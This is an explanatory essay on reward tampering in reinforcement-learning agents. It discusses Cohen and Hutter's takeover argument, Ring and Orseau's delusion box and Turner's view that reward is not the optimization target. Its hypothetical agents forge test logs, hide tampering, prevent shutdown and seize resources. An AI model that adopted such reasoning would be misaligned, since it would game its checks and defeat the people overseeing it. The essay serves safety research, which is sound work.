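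Agents with no information about the goal can also behave very differently. Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that runs on an untrained network and falls over. They contrast it with a superintelligent robot that maximises a score computed by an untrained network, and may rearrange the whole world to do so. The first robot's policy and the second robot's objective both contain zero bits about what the designers want.

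The inequality also doesn't determine whether the information about G is in the agent's beliefs, P, or in its objective, U. I(G;θ) may be as high for a deceptively aligned agent as for one that shares the designers' goal.

Alignment is often described as the problem of getting enough bits about human values. Each bit halves the number of candidate systems, so enough bits should single out an acceptable one. Critics reply that a channel's capacity is only an upper bound. It limits how many different messages you can send, but doesn't guarantee that the recipient can do anything with them. If you have a perfect telephone line to someone who speaks another language, you still need a translator. The critics conclude that learning what people value is a separate problem from being able to aim a system at anything in particular.

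The critics are right that, in Shannon's sense, a bit can be information about the goal without narrowing the search, as the −r\* agent shows. Replying that such a bit was never information about the goal changes the meaning of "information" to something like "what we know how to use".

### Where the analogy breaks down

A telegraph operator has the codebook before the first message arrives, but training starts without a receiver that can decode reward into a goal, and the scores help to build one. If working software, passed tests and a logged 1 always occur together in training, the record is consistent with any of the three being the goal. The choice between them then depends on the network's starting point and the tendencies of the training algorithm.

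A radio also has no preference about what it receives and cannot change the broadcast, whereas a coding agent may prefer some scores to others and may be able to write to the log. If it enters a 1 every time, the new scores no longer depend on what the designers want, so they carry no information about it. The inequality still holds, but the agent can learn nothing more about the goal from further training on these scores. Researchers studying corrupted reward channels look for designs that cope with this problem.

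Even an honest agent affects how much of the message gets through, because training scores only the programs the agent writes. If it never writes one that deletes a customer's files, no score will show that the designers object to such deletions. In this respect, training resembles a game of twenty questions in which the agent picks the questions, often without knowing it.

A more basic objection is that a reward need not be a statement about the goal. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives the example of a trainer who rewards a dog when its front paws leave the ground for a moment. The trainer doesn't value this movement for itself, but rewards it because it helps the dog learn to stand on its hind legs. Similarly, designers might reward a coding agent early in training for any program that compiles.

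The objection is right that an agent would misunderstand the trainer if it read each reward as the sentence "this was good". But the rewards still depend on what the trainer wants, so they carry information about it for anyone who understands the method, and the inequality applies to them too.

### Reward as value and reward as evidence

An agent that observes or predicts its reward could treat it in two ways. On the *constitutive* reading, reward is the value that the agent seeks, so a higher number is a better outcome by definition. On the *evidential* reading, the agent seeks something it cannot observe directly, and reward is evidence of how much of it there is. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* used these terms and gave a simple model of the evidential case:

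r = v + ε

Here v is the value the agent is after, r is the reward it observes, and ε is a random error that averages zero.

The readings lead to different behaviour when the agent can forge a score. Suppose the coding agent thinks that its program has an even chance of working. Working programs pass the tests 99% of the time, and broken ones pass 20% of the time. If the tests run and the log shows a 1, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the program works as

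(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

If the agent writes the 1 itself, the log will show a 1 whether or not the program works, so the chance that the program works stays at 0.5. Forging the score therefore achieves nothing by the evidential agent's standard, but the constitutive agent values a forged 1 as much as an earned one.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a talk about natural minds, defends the evidential reading. It starts from two demands on reward that seem to conflict. Reward has to be simple enough for inborn signals, such as the taste of rich food, to supply it. It also has to be what the agent ultimately aims at, yet people pursue science or love without treating them as mere means to such signals. De Font-Reaulx proposes separating the two roles. Reward signals update the mind's estimates of a hidden quantity, called *basic value*, and the mind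 aims at basic value.

The talk compares this to vision. Light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. A forged reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter determines basic value. The agent assigns probabilities to the parameter's possible settings and revises them after each observation. Its beliefs converge on the true setting if its model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading.

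A simpler learner can do without Bayes' rule. *Temporal-difference learning* keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each situation s and corrects it by the surprise

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the situation that follows. If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese with a reward of 1, its estimate for the sound goes up. These estimates also converge on basic value if the rewards are right on average and the learner can keep a separate entry for each situation. They fail to converge when the signal is systematically misleading, as when basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

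Flawed tests could mislead a coding agent in the same way. If a shortcut that returns the expected answers always scores 1, an evidential agent that trusts its scores will come to rate shortcuts highly, even if it never forges a score. The convergence result for temporal-difference learning does not protect against forgery, because the update uses r regardless of its source. A forged 1 raises the estimate as much as an earned one. To discount the forgery, the agent needs a model of how the number got into the log, as in the example with Bayes' rule.

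In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, its author was not persuaded that the distinction applies to reward functions. The author regarded a reward function as simply "whatever function occupies this particular slot" in a learning algorithm, and thought how the trained agent relates to that function was a question for computer science. When the author asked for an algorithm of each kind, the commenter offered temporal-difference learning as constitutive. The commenter knew of no established algorithm that was a good example of the evidential kind, but thought some Bayesian methods could be adapted. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function, uses similar ideas.

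The author's reply is right about trained policies, because calling a reward evidential does not make a network treat it as evidence. The two readings are more useful as descriptions of agents that training might produce. The commenter also expected an agent that treats reward as evidence to be wary of irreversible actions, since it might later learn that it was wrong about what is valuable.

### Decoding what the designers meant

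An evidential agent needs some idea of where its evidence comes from. People usually design reward to convey something. A proposed *communication prior* would build this assumption into an AI, so that it considers both a message's literal meaning and why people chose it.

Let X be the intended meaning and M the message. The AI first makes a literal guess, P₀(X | M), by updating on the content of M. It then updates again on the assumption that the sender picked M to make the literal guess as accurate as possible:

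P₁(X | M) ∝ P(M maximises P₀(X | M) | X) × P₀(X | M)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the designers are equally likely to want programs that are only correct or programs that are both correct and fast. They can supply correctness tests alone or add a time limit. Correctness tests alone are literally compatible with both goals, so P₀ gives each goal a probability of 0.5. A time limit is compatible only with wanting speed, so designers who wanted speed would have made that clearest by adding one. If there is no time limit, P₁ therefore gives probability 1 to the goal of correctness alone. The AI can repeat the step, assuming the designers foresaw this reasoning too, but in this example the answer stays the same.

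That certainty depends on the designers choosing their messages perfectly. If designers who want speed forget to include the time limit three times in ten, then when there is no time limit, the probability that they want only correctness is just 0.77 or so. To be useful in alignment, the prior therefore needs a realistic model of how people choose their words and write their tests. An agent with such a model might notice that it can edit the test file and conclude that the designers had overlooked this, whereas a more literal agent would see nothing wrong with editing it. The agent with the realistic model might even treat a bug in its own source code as a mistake and work out what the programmers meant.

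The proposal is attractive because the designers' first attempt would only have to be close enough for the AI to correct the remaining errors. The AI would still need to start with a reasonably accurate model of people and an objective that refers to what they want. An agent that cared only about the log could decode the designers' intentions perfectly and use them to predict when somebody would check the log.

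## Why an agent that infers its goal from reward may choose the reward itself

An agent that treats its score as evidence of working software gains nothing by forging the score, but it may first have to learn what the score is evidence of. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent in this position, which learns about its goal from what it observes. Its designers send it a large reward to show that something has satisfied them, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that". It then has a reason to interfere with how its reward arrives.

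### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent does not know in advance how its actions affect the number, so it has to learn this.

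No real designer has such a box, but the example includes one to rule out a badly chosen measure as the cause of the outcome. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he is not keen on the term "specification gaming", a common name for exploiting a flawed reward function, because he thinks it suggests that a more careful specification would have prevented the problem. Even a perfect measure has to reach the agent through some physical device.

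After a while, the agent has a record in which its reward always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Cohen calls one hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, the *distal* model, because the box is further from the agent's own computation. The other, the *proximal* model, is that reward equals the number the camera sees. For the coding agent, the distal model might be that reward is 1 when the program works, and the proximal model that reward is 1 when the log contains a 1.

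As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict the same reward, so more of the same data will not help the agent choose between them. The agent could test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it has to give up the distal model.

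The experiment can only support the camera model, because reward reaches the agent only through the camera. Cutting the wire behind the camera could refute that model, but only in favour of a model about the wire, which is even closer to the agent. After the experiment with the paper, the agent also knows how to get a reward of 1 whatever state the world is in.

### Six assumptions

The paper's conclusion rests on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them in an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Slightly simplified, they are:

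1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human would.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. An advanced agent probably does not have a large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
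4. An experiment to separate the two models costs little according to both of them.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four lead the agent to test the two models and then to intervene. The last two concern whether it would succeed against people who tried to stop it.

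Cohen means Assumption 1 to include the agent modelling where its reward comes from, and in an exchange about the essay he said he regretted that the wording failed to make this clear. His illustration is an agent that talks with a depressed patient, which could hardly outperform a human therapist without thinking of possible causes for the depression. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel give the assumption some support by proving that any agent able to generalise to multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But the environments in their proof have no reward function, so the theorem does not show that the agent models the source of its reward.

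Assumption 2 does not have to hold, since Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates it. The agent plans for the worst case among the models it finds plausible, so it tends to avoid novel actions. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption, unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent this.

Assumption 5 fails if the designers can restrict the agent's actions so tightly that theoretical arguments rule out interference. Assumption 6 is nearly true by definition for the agents that worry Cohen most, because he calls an AI "dangerously advanced" only when it could take over the world if it wanted to.

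In the essay, Cohen also estimates how likely the assumptions are to fail, deliberately erring towards optimism. His estimates cover extremely advanced agents whose developers don't try to avoid the six assumptions. He gives a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of these agents, a 30% chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30% of them, and a 10% chance that all of them violate at least one assumption. These figures are one author's judgements, and nobody has yet built an agent on which to check them.

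All of this concerns agents that plan over the long term to achieve a goal. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think arguments that systems trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction fail, including Hubinger and colleagues' argument for deceptive alignment.

### When the record favours the proximal model

Assumption 3 depends on how much more complicated the proximal model is than the distal one. Cohen thinks the assumption would fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards and played chess. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a much shorter theory than "the world is Earth, where a computer simulates chess games and one of its memory cells records who won". It is also hard to see how the agent could test the longer theory by moving chess pieces.

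An agent that does useful work in the economy needs to know about computers, cameras and offices anyway. Once its world model includes these things, the proximal model only has to refer to them. Cohen expects developers to build many advanced agents on top of pretrained world models, which would make referring to them even easier. He adds that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably also dismiss other reasonable hypotheses, making it less competent.

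We can measure both complexity and evidence in bits. In one common scheme, each extra bit in a model's description halves the model's initial probability. Each observation then adds −log₂ p bits to the description length, where p is the observation's probability under the model. The model with the lowest total is the most probable.

If the log has always matched real success, the distal and proximal models incur the same cost on the data, and the shorter one keeps its initial advantage. But real logs contain errors. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that the log departs from real success in 0.5% of 10,000 training episodes, and that the agent can tell for itself whether each program worked. A distal model that treats the 50 departures as random noise has an average cost per episode of

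H(0.005) = −0.005 log₂ 0.005 − 0.995 log₂ 0.995 ≈ 0.0454 bits

This comes to about 454 bits over the whole record. Suppose that every departure happened when the test server was overloaded, and that the agent could see the server's load. A model that predicts the log from the state of the logging system then gets all 10,000 entries right and needs almost no extra bits to encode them. It is therefore more probable than the other model as long as its description is less than about 454 bits longer. If the departures are unpredictable, both models need the 454 bits, and the record doesn't make either more probable.

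So an agent may come to favour a model of the logging system without tampering with anything. But the 454 bits are evidence only against the simple distal model. A patched version, in which reward tracks working software except when the server is overloaded, would predict the record just as well. The patched model and the proximal model make different predictions about what happens if the agent itself writes a 1 into the log, which does not happen in any ordinary episode.

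One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the designers could settle the matter in advance by holding up the sheet of paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the correction also has to reach the agent, for example through a button press. The agent can then adopt the model that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which is a little more complicated than the original proximal model. He thought that enough interventions of this kind might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to look into it.

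### When a test is worth its cost

Assumption 4 requires an experiment that the agent can run with little loss of reward. Cohen argues that anyone who denies such an experiment exists has a heavy burden of proof, because they are claiming that an extremely capable agent could not find one. How small the loss must be depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Cohen says an agent should not run the test if it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

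Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coding agent earns an average of 0.9 per step by writing programs, and that it could instead spend one step writing a 1 into the log. If the distal model is right, that step earns nothing, so the agent loses the 0.9 it would have earned. If the proximal model is right, the step earns 1 and the agent can keep doing it, so it gains an extra 0.1 per step from then on.

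Let γ be the agent's *discount factor*, which means that each step counts γ times as much as the step before. A gain of 0.1 per step for ever is then worth 0.1/(1 − γ). If the agent gives the proximal model probability q, the test is worth making when

q × 0.1/(1 − γ) > (1 − q) × 0.9

With γ = 0.9, q must be above 47%. With γ = 0.99, anything above about 8% is enough, and with γ = 0.999, anything above 0.9%. A far-sighted agent will therefore test a hypothesis that it considers quite unlikely. (The calculation leaves out the risk that somebody notices.)

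### Making the reward continue

An agent that has accepted the proximal model wants the camera to keep detecting a 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all interfere with the camera, and The Conversation points out that the agent could always use more energy to reduce these risks.

In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that can cut its chance of missing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. People would consider that improvement too small to justify building a fortress, but a pure reward-maximiser gives no weight to the energy this would use. People need the same energy to grow food, among other things, and assumptions 5 and 6 apply here.

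An agent convinced of the distal model, in which reward tracks the number on the box, might still take control of a great deal, but only to make the world better, as measured perfectly by the box. If the reward instead came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, the distal model would give the agent a reason for restraint, because a takeover might make that person unhappy.

Whether seizing the reward is worthwhile depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose it can go on working for 0.9 per step, or spend ten unpaid steps securing a reward of 1 per step for ever:

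| Discount factor | Keep working | Secure the reward first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 | 0.9¹⁰ × 1/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 | 0.99¹⁰ × 1/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 90.4 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent keeps working. At 0.99, it secures the reward, but only by a small margin. Working would be better if the attempt took an eleventh unrewarded step, or if it had a 0.5% chance of failing and leaving the agent with no reward ever again. At 0.999, the attempt is worth making even with a 9% chance of such a failure.

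Cohen argues that a far-sighted agent would not simply overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, because somebody would notice and shut it down. It would also have to prevent the shutdown. He infers that an agent too weak to take over would avoid doing anything that looked bad. If he is right, such an agent's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more power. The inference does not cover short-sighted agents, which would lose less from a shutdown.

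The exception Cohen stresses most is a short horizon, but he warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour's reward might be able to break the clock that ends the hour. The designers then have to ask how long it would take to break the clock, which may be much less time than seizing the world would take.

He also doubts that other reward-maximising systems could be trusted to restrain such an agent. The agent could offer to secure maximal reward for them too, and they would have no reason to refuse. When the hosts suggested giving two evenly matched agents opposite goals, he called the arrangement unstable, because either might win as soon as it gained an edge. He admitted that his picture of this came "without real justification".

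### The delusion box

Cohen and colleagues describe how an agent could come to pursue the reward it observes. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had earlier asked what idealised agents would do if they could choose their own observations. Their *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a short program. The box runs this program on each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports a reward of 1.

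Ring and Orseau compare four types of agent:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its observed rewards over a fixed number of future steps | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking them is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
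| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible | Not consistently, because the box hides the world from it |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they work out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

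P > 1/(2 − r̄)

This threshold is about 67% if the agent expects 0.5 without the box, and about 91% if it expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box even though its objective doesn't include reward. Its goal is a condition on what it observes, so false observations satisfy it as well as true ones. It also has to blind itself to the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions that Olds and Milner (1954) put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains to increase "reward" directly.

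So far, an agent has nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They consider a special case in which the code can only be the original or that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. They also assume that the original agent can overwrite its reward without losing any information about the world. An optimal agent then sets the box to output 1. It receives 1 at every step while its original code stays intact, and 0 after the environment replaces that code with the simpleton's.

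Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is the original. A *survival agent*, which values only keeping its original code, has the same objective, so the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically. This result covers agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly, but they do not prove it. They call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems.

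The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning, but intact code is not enough to satisfy it. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine, but their argument shows only that it would not deceive itself. For example, a coding agent that wanted to learn as much as possible would have no particular reason to deliver working software.

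### Learning about means while keeping the goal

Critics of Cohen's essay accept that a capable agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, but deny that it must then adopt reward as its goal. One critic gives the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. He may still refuse to try them because he expects that they would change what he cares about. More generally, a competent agent can learn from its observations how to achieve its final goals without changing those goals, and it has a reason to protect them.

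Suppose an agent's fixed goal is a better world. When it puts the sheet of paper in front of the camera, it learns that it receives the camera's number whatever the box shows. It concludes that the reading is worthless while the paper is there, and takes the paper down. An agent that maximises predicted reward learns the same fact but leaves the paper up. The experiment refutes the distal model as a theory of which number the agent will receive, but not the claim that the state of the world is what matters.

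Cohen starts with tasks in which the agent has to discover what counts as success. For example, it might face one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 plays of each. To do well, it must use the early plays to find out what produces reward and the later ones to produce as much as possible. His critics said that people do this by starting with ideas about what success in a game looks like and adjusting them to the particular game. Cohen replied that when reward measures success, looking for the cause of success amounts to looking for the cause of reward. An agent that has learned to look for the cause of reward in games would at least consider doing so elsewhere, and would find that it worked.

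He also argues that an agent satisfies assumptions 1 to 4 if it revises its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success, whatever its deeper motive. He compares this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, which we can do without knowing why he would try.

This argument applies to an agent that pursues the observed score however it is produced. It does not apply to one critic's example of a player who wants a high score but not by cheating. That player uses the score to learn the rules and then has no interest in a forged one. Both agents can do equally well in 50 honest plays of a new game, so we cannot tell which one we have from its competence at new games. Another critic adds that an agent that seizes the scoreboard is not even good at games. A human judge would agree, but a training algorithm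 that reads the scoreboard would rate the cheat higher than an honest player.

People seem to be a counterexample to Cohen's view, since most do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. He replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners and that many of their goals are innate, so they do not have to infer them from a signal they could tamper with. This reply is partly convincing, but it also limits his argument, because a language model that learned from human writing before it received any reward is not a pure reinforcement learner either.

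The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent built to predict its reward and choose whatever brings the most. For other trained agents, we need a further reason to think that the learned goal is the observed score rather than a fairly won score. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that there is no such reason for agents trained with policy gradients, at least when they do not plan with a model of their environment.

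An agent with fixed goals might still interfere with its reward. The same essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who expects an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop updates from changing its values. This could look just like a reward-maximiser taking the button, but once updates stopped, only the reward-maximiser would keep pressing it.

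## Why a policy shaped by reward may not want reward

The agent in Cohen's argument predicts its reward and picks the action it expects to bring the most. Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to expect this of trained agents in general. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he questions whether a policy that reward has shaped, one update at a time, would want reward at all.

Turner calls a reward-seeker a "reward optimizer" and defines it only by its choices, whether or not it has an explicit idea of reward. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, but not as their main goal. He also claims that a reward function is a poor statement of how good each outcome is and is more like a training schedule. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations.

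### What an update strengthens

Suppose you go out for pizza, and the taste of the first bite releases reward in your brain. Your brain then works out which thoughts and decisions led to the bite, a process called *credit assignment*, and makes them more likely in similar situations. They might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite". Neither is about reward. If you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have received some of the credit, and after many such meals you would care more about reward itself. Turner accepts that an agent could become a reward-seeker this way, but he thinks the most direct route requires an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

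Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and the position of its arm, so the updates strengthen routines that deal with those things. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again. Turner sees no reason for a robot whose past updates concerned rubbish to want that.

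Early in training, an agent might also think "putting rubbish away leads to reward, so I'll do it", and training might strengthen that thought. Turner replies that if the room is blue, the agent might equally think "putting rubbish away leads to a blue wall", yet nobody expects training to produce a robot obsessed with blue walls. This comparison is not quite fair, because reward comes only when the robot does its job. The wall is blue whatever the robot does, so thinking about it does not help the robot choose. A better comparison is the sound of the bin lid closing, which accompanies every success. Turner makes this point too, arguing that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with it.

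Turner has revised the essay twice in ways that affect the argument. The original version said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue of policy-gradient methods in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A policy-gradient update changes the parameters in whichever direction raises the probability of a rewarded attempt fastest, so the parts of the network that change most need not be the parts that produced the attempt. For example, a coding agent might write a good program out of habit while another part of its network predicts what the tests will accept. The update could strengthen that part's influence on future programs, even though the prediction had little effect on this one.

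In September 2023 Turner added that the essay is about *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which do not plan by using a learned model to predict the results of actions. These methods include REINFORCE, which Williams introduced, and PPO, a popular later method.

### Earlier versions of the claim

Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 paper, had made a similar point in *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a talk he gave that year. He distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. He too uses evolution as an example, and argues that if people cared about replication directly, donating sperm or eggs would be far more common.

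Mikulik also uses the maze agent that has only seen red doors. If we freeze its policy before testing it in new mazes, any difference between an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things must be in their policies. Mikulik concludes that we cannot assume a trained agent is optimising for its reward.

He goes further and says that reward cannot be the policy's objective, because "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This seems too strong, since people save money for grandchildren they will never meet, and a policy can represent reward without ever receiving any.

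Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes the system that does the training from the agents it produces. Rewards inform and direct the training system, but they are not a source of value for the agents. He mentions *reward shaping*, in which researchers reward steps on the way to a goal, as the dog trainer did. He also notes that developers keep varying their training systems and selecting among them, so a reward function is one adjustable part of a longer research process. When a commenter quoted these passages to Turner, Turner agreed that Drexler had made the point well before him.

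Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, thought it had already made Turner's point. In the comments on Turner's essay, Hubinger said the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knows how to make an agent optimise a specified reward function. Van Merwijk said that the strengthening of earlier computations was "completely core to our story of deception". In that story, a deceptively aligned agent keeps its hidden objective because good scores strengthen whatever earned them, including that objective. Turner replied that he still regularly had to correct people about this, including a senior researcher. Van Merwijk answered that, if so, those people had evidently not understood Turner's explanation either.

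Van Merwijk and Turner accept roughly the same account of what an update does, but van Merwijk concludes from it that the agent seeks high scores as a means to something else, while Turner concludes that the agent may not seek them at all.

### An agent that never tampers

A policy-gradient update can only use attempts that the agent makes. Suppose that in any one training episode there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coding agent overwrites its log with a 1. The probability that this happens at least once in 100,000 episodes is

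1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

So in more than nine out of ten training runs, no update would reinforce tampering. The agent could finish training with a very high score and no tendency to tamper with the log.

However, the example depends heavily on its numbers. If the chance of tampering were one in a million per answer, a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, about 5.3 million answers, would have about a 99.5% chance of including some tampering. A single case might not matter much, but suppose each rewarded case doubled the chance of the next. The first case would take a million episodes on average, the second another half a million, the third another quarter of a million, and so on, so tampering would become common after about two million episodes. A low starting probability therefore delays tampering, but prevents it only if training ends early enough.

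Some theorems in reinforcement learning textbooks seem to imply that a trained agent will seek out reward. *Value iteration*, for instance, estimates the value of every situation by repeatedly passing value back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner replies that an agent in the real world cannot meet the conditions of these theorems, because trying every action at least once would soon kill it.

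That is a good reason to doubt that agents will discover every distant source of reward, but a log file in the agent's own working folder is nearby. Daniel Filan suggests that an agent will do roughly what maximises reward in situations it reaches easily during training, and that the uncertainty is about what it will do in other situations. Van Merwijk similarly expects agents to seize their reward only if training gave them the option. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

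Training can also make an agent more likely to take an action it has never tried. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, points out that this happens when a network generalises from one action to similar ones. A coding agent that earns reward for repairing broken test files might become more likely to edit test files that already work.

The researcher Wei Dai described how an agent might make the first attempt on purpose. Suppose the agent sees its reward as part of its input, wonders out of curiosity whether to try to increase it, and decides against it. Dai suggested that training would then nudge the agent towards deciding in favour, because that would raise expected reward. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, objected that the algorithm "is not that clever". If the agent never decides in favour, it never gets the higher reward that would reinforce that decision.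 Dai's point is correct for the exact gradient, but Pope's objection holds in practice because a finite sample usually misses attempts that the agent almost never makes. Another commenter thought that an agent that had tried hard for reward even once would probably keep pursuing it.

### Declining the reward

A capable agent could avoid ever having that first experience. The robot that wants the rubbish put away may predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish, and so leave the button alone.

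Steven Byrnes gave a similar example earlier, in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020). He imagines that an alien wanted us to take a certain drug, so it designed our brains to develop a craving for the drug as soon as they detect it. Anyone who works this out and stays away from the drug defeats the mechanism, which Byrnes counts as a failure of inner alignment. Designers who don't want their agent to tamper with its reward would welcome the same failure. But an agent that can foresee and avoid changes to its goals may also avoid changes its designers want.

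A commenter on Turner's essay gave a longer example, which Turner approved. In it, training rewards an agent for human approval. This first strengthens honest and considerate behaviour, and the agent realises only later that tricking people would also earn approval. By then it cares about honesty, so it avoids anything close to trickery because it might learn to like the results. Filan doubted this because a complex environment should also reward the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that habit would push the agent towards subtle manipulation. Turner answered that the agent would refine the habit to exclude experiments that would obviously change its values for the worse, just as he is curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime.

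Hubinger and colleagues seem to predict the opposite. Their robot on the grid collects the training reward to protect its goal, whereas Turner's robot refuses a reward for the same reason. Byrnes explains the difference by the kind of learning each argument assumes. Hubinger and colleagues mostly consider updates at the end of an episode, which preserve policies that score well, whatever their reasons, somewhat as evolution acts on a species. Byrnes considers an agent that keeps learning while it acts, so that a reward changes what it wants, as a drug does.

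Suppose the coding agent makes 16 attempts at a problem that is too hard to solve honestly, and it could forge a pass on any of them. If it leaves the log alone in all 16, every attempt scores 0 and the parameters don't change. If it tampers in one attempt and scores 1, that attempt's R − b is 1, while each of the others has an R − b of −1/15, or about −0.07. The update then makes tampering more likely. Refusing to tamper protects the agent's goal only if the agent refuses almost every time, which may be hard to guarantee when a policy samples its actions at random.

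### Foreseeing a reward without having tried it

The one-in-a-million figure applies to an agent that tampers by accident. An agent that understands its surroundings could read the script that writes the log and see that an extra line would produce a 1. If it chooses plans by the reward it predicts, it will tamper the first time it notices the opportunity and expects to get away with it. A record of 100,000 episodes without tampering would then be weak evidence that it won't tamper in the next one.

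Jacob Cannell raised this objection in the comments on Turner's essay, while discussing an agent that likes raspberries and realises that blueberries would bring it more reward. He argued that if the agent can predict how a reward will change its values, it must have a good model of its own training. He found it bizarre that such an agent would use the model to predict updates but not to get more reward. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would choose the blueberries. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain, and that his agent would care about reward only as a secondary value.

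They may both be right, about different agents. Predicting reward does not by itself make an agent want it, but EfficientZero's designers built it to choose actions by predicted reward. A policy trained without a model is not built that way. It might learn to choose by predicted reward, or it might learn to use its predictions to pursue something else.

Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment to separate the cases. An agent in a small grid world does a simple task near its starting point. Later, an automatic system sets a row of buttons elsewhere in the grid, and their final pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the system sets the buttons to match the agent's performance, and in the rest it sets them at random. Steiner expected that an agent trained by plain gradient descent would learn the task and almost never learn to use the buttons, as long as pressing them at random usually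 led to a very bad reward. He expected a sizeable fraction of model-based agents to learn to set the buttons themselves. He thought an agent designed for thorough exploration, such as Agent57, would be even better at working out what the buttons did. Turner said these forecasts sounded like ones he would make.

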